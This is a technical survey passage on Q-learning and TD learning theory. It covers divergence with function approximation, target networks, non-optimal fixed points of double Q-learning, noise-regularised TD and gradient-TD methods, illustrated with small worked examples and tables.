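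Divergence seems less permanent with neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) first changes the two-state example so that the estimates are w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), with u also learned. The estimates grow at first, then converge to zero. The paper then tests variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. No true value in these games can exceed 100, because the rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99. With ordinary Q-learning targets, 61% of runs produced estimates above that limit. Estimates often climbed above a million and then fell back below 100, and none grew without bound. The experiments do not show why the estimates return, and no theorem guarantees that they will.

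A wrong answer can also be stable. Suppose that in the two-state example γ is now 0.4, the move from the first state to the second gives a reward of 1, and the episode ends at the second with no further reward. The true values are 1 and 0. If the learner updates only the first state, the error is 1 + 0.8w − w, which is zero at w = 5, so the estimates are 5 and 10. With α = 0.1, each step shrinks the distance to w = 5 by 2%. Noise of size 0.01 per step makes w fluctuate by about 0.05 around 5. Larger noise only widens the fluctuation, because it does not change the point towards which the updates pull w. The learner would need different data to find better values.

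### One regression and a sequence of regressions

The escape theorems apply to one part of deep Q-learning. Training against a frozen target network is an ordinary regression in the online weights w, as *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) also points out. If the data distribution is also fixed and the network is smooth enough, perturbed gradient descent finds an approximate second-order stationary point of the regression loss within the number of steps that Jin and colleagues proved. The maximum in the Q-learning target causes no difficulty because it is computed from the frozen network and does not depend on w. The loss is never negative, so f(x₀) − f* is at most the loss at the start of the regression.

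Each new target defines a new loss, and a saddle of one loss may be a minimum of the next. For the chain of two weights a and b from earlier, the loss is ½(ab − y)² with target y. The point a = b = 0 is a strict saddle if y = 1 but a global minimum if y = 0, so progress made by escaping it under the first target can be lost when the target changes.

Solving every regression perfectly may not help either. In the two-state example with values w and 2w, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the frozen target for the first state is 1.8 times the old weight. The regression is convex, with one minimum and no saddles. In each target update, the learner takes K steps and then copies the new weight into the target. The next table shows the factor by which each target update multiplies w, both in this example and in a variant where the second state has feature −2.

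| Steps between target updates (K) | Factor with features 1 and 2 | Factor with features 1 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.52 | −0.82 |
| 12 | 1.57 | −1.01 |
| 100 | 1.80 | −1.80 |

With features 1 and 2, w diverges for every K. A larger K only slows the growth, so w takes 90 steps to grow a thousandfold when K = 1 and about 1,200 when K = 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues also note that a target network slows the divergence in this kind of example but does not prevent it.

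With features 1 and −2, TD learning converges, but with K = 12 or more steps per target, w overshoots zero by more at each target update and diverges. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why this can happen. With linear features, TD learning and the methods that take more steps per target all solve the same system of linear equations, but they multiply each correction by different matrices, so one method can converge where another diverges.

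For a full table of values, the outer sequence does have a guarantee, which comes from the contraction of the Bellman operator. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, let Eₙ be the largest error in the table after n target updates, and eₙ the expected largest error that the inner regression makes in approximating the exact Bellman update. Then, on average,

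Eₙ₊₁ ≤ γEₙ + eₙ.

If every regression leaves an error of e, the error in the table can settle as high as e/(1 − γ), which is 10e for γ = 0.9. Rough regressions are good enough early on, when the contraction removes much more error than they add, but later ones have to be more accurate. Weissmann and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the number of steps per target in proportion to γ^(−2n/3), or about 7% per target update for γ = 0.9. Keeping the number constant increases the samples needed by a logarithmic factor. Their theory covers only tables. In their tests on a small grid world and a lunar-landing game, short periods between target updates sometimes failed entirely, while long ones learned slowly but succeeded.

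Escaping saddles of the inner loss may reduce eₙ in this recursion if the run does not end in a poor local minimum. A small loss does not guarantee a small eₙ, though, because the loss is an average over the data and eₙ is the largest error in any entry, including entries that the data rarely cover. The choice of inner optimiser does not affect γ, which comes from the Bellman operator. With a neural network in place of the table, even an exact regression may not give a contraction, as the factor of 1.8 shows.

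Noise also adds error in the outer loop. If perturbations leave every regression off by 0.01 in some entry, the final error can reach 0.1 when γ = 0.9, and 1 when γ = 0.99. A learner that uses noise to escape saddles in the inner loop should therefore reduce the noise before copying the weights into the target.

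## Non-optimal fixed points in Q-learning and the use of noise there

Ren and colleagues compared the non-optimal fixed points of double Q-learning to saddle points, using an example small enough to check by hand. One of the example's two non-optimal fixed points repels nearby estimates, as a saddle point would, but the other attracts them, so a small perturbation does not help them escape. Both exist only because the updates contain random errors. Other work has used noise to help Bellman updates converge, but not in the way perturbed gradient descent does.

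### Why double Q-learning underestimates

Ordinary Q-learning computes its target from the largest of several estimates, which is more likely than the others to contain an error on the high side, so the target is too high on average. For example, if two actions are each worth 100 and each estimate has an independent error uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the larger estimate averages 100.33. In a small test problem, *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) found that this bias grows with the standard deviation of the errors.

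Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates with separate errors. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. With two actions both worth 100, the result averages exactly 100. If one action is better, the first set sometimes picks the wrong one. With actions worth 100.26 and 100, it picks the better action 62% of the time, so the result averages 100.16, which is 0.10 less than the better action is worth.

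### A Bellman operator with errors

Ren and colleagues asked what happens to this small bias when the learner repeats the update many times. They used a model that Thrun and Schwartz introduced in 1993, in which the learner computes the exact output of the Bellman operator at each iteration and adds a random error to each entry. The errors represent the regression error in deep Q-learning, where a network never fits its targets exactly. For double Q-learning, the learner makes two copies of the output with separate errors.

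An approximate fixed point is a list V of state values that this noisy update leaves unchanged on average. At least one exists if the errors have a continuous distribution. Every approximate fixed point of double Q-learning is the true value function of the randomised policy that picks the action with the highest noisy estimate. This is because the errors in the second set of estimates average zero and are independent of the choice of action, so the chosen action contributes its exact target on average, and V satisfies the Bellman equation of that policy. Double Q-learning therefore has no approximate fixed point that overestimates the best achievable values.

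Ren and colleagues proved that if raising one target by a small amount can raise the operator's expected output by more than that amount, the operator has more than one fixed point in some decision problem. Double Q-learning meets this condition because a higher target for the better action raises both the value the learner gets when it picks that action and the probability that it picks it.

Earlier work left open whether ordinary Q-learning can have several fixed points in this model. The expected update has exactly one fixed point. Adding the same errors to two lists of targets does not change the differences between them, so the contraction argument from the first section still applies.

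### Three fixed points in a problem with two states

In the example, γ = 0.99, and every action in the second state earns 1 and keeps the agent there, so that state is worth 100. In the first state the agent can stay and earn 1.1, or move to the second state and earn 1. The best policy is to stay forever, which is worth 110. The errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

Let V be the estimate for the first state, and suppose that the estimate for the second has settled at 100. The target for staying is 1.1 + 0.99V and the target for moving is 100, so staying has an advantage of D = 0.99V − 98.9. The expected new value of V is

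100 + pD, with p = 1 − (2 − D)²/8 for D between 0 and 2,

where p is the probability that the errors let the learner pick staying. For larger D, p is 1. The next table lists the three fixed points that Ren and colleagues found, with the slope of this expected update at each. As before, a fixed point is unstable if the slope is above 1.

| Value of the first state | Probability of picking "stay" | Slope | Nearby estimates |
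|---|---|---|---|
| 100.162 | 62.2% | 0.73 | Move closer |
| 101.159 | 92.9% | 1.15 | Move away |
| 110 | 100% | 0.99 | Move closer |

An estimate of 100.6 becomes 100.55 on average and continues down to 100.162. An estimate of 101.3 becomes 101.32 and continues up to 110.

Since the expected update changes only one number here, it is a gradient step on some function of V. That function has a shallow minimum at 100.162, a maximum at 101.159 and a much deeper minimum at 110. Leaving the shallow minimum takes a climb of 0.035, while returning from 110 takes a climb of 0.365.

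The saddle analogy therefore fits only the middle point. A tiny push there grows by 15% per iteration, although half of all pushes lead to the poor minimum. At 100.162 a tiny push dies out, and the learner escapes only if its estimate rises by 1.0. Perturbed gradient descent can't be relied on to produce such a rise, for the same reason that it does not cross from one valley to another.

The learner is also likely to end up at the poor fixed point. If every update equalled its average, the learner would end at 100.162 from any starting point where both states have the same value.

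Adding noise to the updates would make things worse. If the errors were between −0.6 and 0.6, the two bad fixed points would not exist, and every run would go to 110 on average. The bad fixed points appear when the range reaches about ±0.65. With errors between −2 and 2, the repelling point moves up to 103.1 while the poor one stays near 100.1, so the learner has to climb three times as far to escape. Unlike at a saddle, noise in this example hides the difference between two actions, which the learner needs to detect.

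Ordinary Q-learning has a unique fixed point in this problem, but that fixed point is no better. Its values are about 133.5 for the first state and 133.3 for the second, far above the true values, and the learner chooses to stay only 60% of the time.

Ren and colleagues describe the bad points as relatively stationary but not static, since a series of lucky errors can carry the learner away. They simulated 1,000 runs with Gaussian errors, starting from 100 and moving 1% of the way to the noisy output at each iteration. After 200,000 iterations, nearly a third of the runs had not found the optimal solution. Without errors, a learner would have closed 90% of the gap to 110 in about 23,000 iterations. They take this slow escape as evidence that the points resemble saddles, but we would also expect slow escape if noise had to carry a run over a barrier.

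Bad fixed points that attract the iterates also occur outside this model. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (2025) shows that Q-learning with linear features can converge to one solution when another has a better policy.

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same in a predator–prey game for QMIX, a method that combines the value estimates of several agents. Pairs of actions that avoid the prey are stable when the agents rarely explore, but not when they often act at random. Random actions help there because they change the data, which changes the set of stable points.

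### A lower bound instead of a random push

Ren and colleagues took from the theory of perturbed gradient descent only the idea that a well-chosen disturbance could rule out bad fixed points. They did not try the algorithm itself, because a Bellman update is not a gradient step. Their method, doubly bounded Q-learning, computes a second estimate of each state's value and uses the higher of the two targets.

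The second estimate comes from a table. The learner builds a simplified model of the environment from its stored experience and solves it by repeated Bellman updates that ignore untried actions, which keeps the estimates conservative. For Atari games, the table treats two situations as the same state only if their processed images are identical.

In the two-state problem, a lower bound of 100.5 on the first state's value got the learner away from the poor region. A bound of 100 also seemed to work, because cutting off the low errors raises the average of the rest. With errors between −1 and 1, the bound of 100.5 removes both bad fixed points from the model and leaves only 110. Ren and colleagues call the bound a perturbation, but it is not random, and it changes the update instead of moving the iterate.

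The bound can do harm if the table overestimates a value, since the maximum then passes the error on. It cannot increase the variance of the targets, because raising every value of a random quantity below a fixed level to that level never increases its variance.

They also tested the method on 1,000 random problems with ten states and five actions each, and measured the average errors after 50,000 iterations.

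| Method | Error in the values | Shortfall of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | +33.15 | 0.73 |
| Double Q-learning | −16.36 | 0.68 |
| Doubly bounded Q-learning | +0.37 to +0.54 | 0.61 to 0.62 |

The lower bound nearly removed the error in the values but improved the policies only slightly. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the many nearly optimal policies in these problems. The two-state problem shows another reason why inaccurate values can still lead to a good policy. At the poor fixed point, the exact target is 100.26 for staying and 100 for moving, so an agent that acted on the exact targets would stay and earn the full 110.

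On Atari games, the method learned faster and reached higher scores than double Q-learning with a neural network, based on the median of five runs per game. The table alone did not beat the deep Q-learning methods.

They also measured how much the targets varied between training batches. The variation fell in nine of twelve games, for example from 0.036 to 0.014 in BattleZone. In Zaxxon, where scores improved greatly, it rose slightly, from 0.010 to 0.011, so steadier targets do not explain that gain. Their one practical example of a possible bad fixed point is a Zaxxon policy that never learns to fly through a gate. They offer this as an interpretation, and they did not test whether the network was at a fixed point in the Atari experiments.

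### Wide networks and spurious fixed points

Noise may be unnecessary if the neurons' initial weights are spread out enough. Agazzi and Lu (2019), in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, studied on-policy TD learning with a network that has one very wide hidden layer. The estimated value is the average over neurons of a·φ(s; v), where a is a neuron's output weight, v its inner weights and φ a bounded function of the state. In the limit of infinite width, the network is a distribution of neurons. Agazzi and Lu proved that if TD learning starts from a sufficiently spread-out distribution and converges in this limit, it converges to the true value function.

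Suppose instead that the distribution approaches one with wrong values. Then the average TD error is nonzero in at least one state. TD learning changes the output weight of a neuron with inner weights v at a rate g(v), the average over states of φ(s; v) times the TD error. Because the functions φ can together approximate any value function, g(v) is nonzero for some v. The output weight of a neuron with those inner weights would keep changing, so the distribution could not be at rest.

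This argument needs some neurons to have those inner weights. The distribution covers all possible v at the start, and because it moves continuously, it still does at any finite time. Agazzi and Lu use an approximate gradient structure to handle the limit. Near the supposed fixed point the TD error hardly changes, so g is almost a fixed function. Each neuron then approximately follows the gradient of a·g(v), which depends only on its own weights. Some neurons enter a region that they never leave, where the output weight grows steadily. This changes the network's estimates, so the supposed fixed point cannot be the limit.

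The full update is still not a gradient step, but the argument needs a gradient only near the fixed point and for one neuron at a time. The initial spread of the neurons replaces the random perturbation, because some neurons already lie in a direction that leads away from the fixed point.

The theorem does not bound the time this takes, and it assumes that the run converges, which Agazzi and Lu could not prove in this regime. It also assumes a fixed policy and exact averages, so it does not cover the error-driven fixed points of double Q-learning.

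They proved convergence in another regime, where a large factor multiplies the network's output, so the weights barely move and the network behaves almost like a linear one. When the network has fewer parameters than there are states, TD learning reaches only a local fixed point. They tested this on an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which the possible value functions lie along a spiral. TD learning diverged without the factor and converged with a factor of 100.

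### Noise that makes the fixed point unique

Settai and colleagues add noise at every step of semi-gradient TD and never remove it. Their network also has one wide hidden layer. In each update, every neuron takes a semi-gradient step, shrinks slightly because of a quadratic penalty of strength λ, and receives Langevin noise at a level set by the temperature τ.

For a frozen target, the regression loss is convex in the distribution of neurons, so the noise and the penalty together give it the unique minimiser described earlier. The product ρτ determines how fast the distribution converges to this minimiser, where ρ is a log-Sobolev constant, a measure of how fast Langevin dynamics approach their final distribution.

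The constant L_p bounds how strongly a change in the target distribution affects the loss. For these networks, it is at most γ times the average product of the largest slopes of φ, with respect to the weights, at the current and next states. If ρτ is greater than L_p, two things follow:

- the gap between the loss and its minimum for the current target shrinks at a rate of at least 2(ρτ − L_p);
- when the target distribution moves by some distance, the minimiser moves by at most L_p/(ρτ) times that distance.

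With ρτ = 2 and L_p = 1, for example, the minimiser moves at most half as far as the target. The map from target to minimiser is therefore a contraction, which is why the updates converge exponentially fast to a single fixed point.

The noise shifts this fixed point. If the network can represent the true values, the root-mean-square error over states is at most

√(τK/(1 − γ)),

where K measures how far a distribution of neurons that represents the true values lies from a Gaussian with variance τ/λ. With τ = 0.002, γ = 0.99 and K = 10, the bound is 1.4. The theorem extends to soft Q-learning, but there the error bound also contains a factor of 1/√d_min, where d_min is the share of the data that covers the rarest state–action pair. With γ = 0.99 and d_min = 0.001, the bound multiplies the approximation and noise errors by more than 3,000, so the unique fixed point may still be far from the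 right values.

A small push off a saddle does not change the problem being solved. Settai and colleagues instead add noise permanently, which changes the problem so that it has only one fixed point but also introduces a bias. Their proof does not involve saddle points or escape times.

It is also not clear how much of the stability comes from the noise. They give one explicit way to check the condition, which requires

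λ > BM + L_p,

where B bounds the TD error and M bounds the second derivatives of φ. The noise level τ does not appear, so in this case a strong penalty on the weights does the work. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a sharper estimate of ρ could show that noise matters more. The theorem also assumes infinite width, infinitesimal steps and exact average updates.

### Restoring a true objective

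Gradient-TD methods take a different route and replace the semi-gradient step with steps derived from a real loss. With linear features, the average TD step is b − Aθ, as before, and TD learning stops where this is zero. Let C = ΦᵀDΦ. The mean-squared projected Bellman error,

½(b − Aθ)ᵀC⁻¹(b − Aθ),

measures the Bellman error after projecting it onto what the features can represent. It is a convex quadratic function of θ, so it has no saddle points in the usual sense. If A is invertible, its only minimum is the fixed point of TD learning.

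A gradient step on this loss involves a product of averages, which would again need two samples of the next state. GTD2, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2009, avoids this by learning a second list of weights z that tracks C⁻¹(b − Aθ). After each transition it makes the updates

z ← z + α(δ − φ(s)·z)φ(s),

θ ← θ + α(φ(s) − γφ(s′))(φ(s)·z).

In the earlier example with estimates w and 2w, TD learning made w grow by 8% per step when γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The loss is 0.32w², and an exact gradient step shrinks w by 6.4%. If we learn z at the same time, w and z spiral towards zero, shrinking by about 5% per step.

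Gradient-TD methods minimize the projected Bellman error, and its minimum is still the TD fixed point, so they can stabilize that point but not improve it. In the variant with γ = 0.4 and a reward of 1, the projected Bellman error is zero at w = 5, so GTD2 converges to the same wrong answer as TD learning.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *New Versions of Gradient Temporal Difference Learning*, describe GTD2 as a min–max problem. It minimises over θ and maximises over z the function

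L(θ, z) = z·(b − Aθ) − ½zᵀCz.

The solution is called the saddle point of L, the point where L is lowest along θ and highest along z. This literature uses the term differently from work on perturbed gradient descent, because the algorithm is meant to find this saddle point rather than escape it.

In the example with γ = 0.9, L is 0.8wz − ½z², and its saddle point is w = z = 0, the correct answer. GTD2 descends in w and ascends in z, and converges to this point. Gradient descent on L in both variables would move away from it, with the distance growing by about 14% per step, and a perturbation would only make it start moving away sooner. The same paper compares GTD2 with three new variants on 5,000 random problems and finds that the two that add regularisation tend to converge faster.

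These methods assume that A is invertible. In the variant with a reward of 1, A is zero when γ = 0.5. The target is then always 1 above the estimate, so TD learning increases w forever.

*R-GTD* (Na and Lee, 2026) handles such cases by minimising c times the projected Bellman error plus half the average squared estimate. This loss has a unique minimum even when A is not invertible. For γ = 0.5 the minimum is w = 0. For γ = 0.4 it is w = 4 when c = 100 and 4.88 when c = 1,000, compared with 5 for TD learning. When A is invertible, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/c, but c has to be larger the closer A is to singular.

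Na and Lee proved that their algorithm converges to this minimum with probability one if the step sizes shrink suitably. In a test where the smallest singular value of A was about 10⁻¹³, the algorithm moved stably towards the best representable values in 30 runs. The theory covers only linear features and does not establish how many steps the method needs.

### Parameter noise and resets in practice

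Deep reinforcement learning already uses noise on the weights, but mainly for exploration. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Noisy DQN, which adds noise to the network's weights and learns the size of the noise by gradient descent. The noise makes the agent try different actions, and scores on Atari games rise substantially. According to *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026), the theory behind such methods treats the noisy network as a random guess at the true values and bounds how much reward the agent loses while learning. This theory does not address escape from fixed points. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) says that Langevin noise helps to escape suboptimal regions, but it describes noise added to the gradient of a fixed function.

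Settai and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of training with and without parameter noise, in a small test. They trained a network with 4,096 hidden neurons to evaluate fixed policies in Asterix and Breakout, two games from MinAtar, a simplified version of Atari. All runs used the same 16,384 transitions and the same initial weights, and lasted 200,000 steps. One run had no regularisation, one had a quadratic penalty with λ = 0.1, and five combined the same penalty with parameter noise (τ = 0.002), each with a different random seed.

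On Asterix, the squared TD error of the unregularised run fell and then rose, and the penalty suppressed the rise. On Breakout, the unregularised run was already stable. The noise had only a modest additional effect in both games.

The test does not check the theorem's explicit condition, which would require λ to be at least 15,000 for the network's output scale of 100. The test also does not show whether the learner can escape a bad fixed point, because nobody placed the learner at one or looked for one during learning.

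Resets, which replace some or all of a network's weights with new random ones, are a much larger disturbance. They can restore plasticity, the ability to learn new targets, which deep networks can lose during training. A milder version, shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by 1 − β and adds β times a new random weight (*Plasticine*, 2025).

Results for resets are mixed:

- *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested soft actor-critic, which trains a Q-function alongside a policy. Periodic resets, layer normalisation or both improved final performance on the two harder tasks, but not on the easier task of making a simulated walker run. The advantage of resets grew with the amount of noise in the observations, but not with noise in the actions.
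- *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) compared deep Q-learning with and without resets. The effect differed between environments, and resets could cause lasting losses by destroying useful structure in the network.
- *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tried plasticity injection after 25%, 50% and 75% of training and observed little effect.

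All three concern plasticity. Plasticity injection could not by itself move a learner off a fixed point, because it adds a fresh trainable layer and subtracts a frozen copy of it, so the network's output is unchanged at first. A full reset does move the estimates, but it starts learning over. In the two-state problem of Ren and colleagues, if both values were reset to the same number, the average update would lead them back to the poor fixed point.
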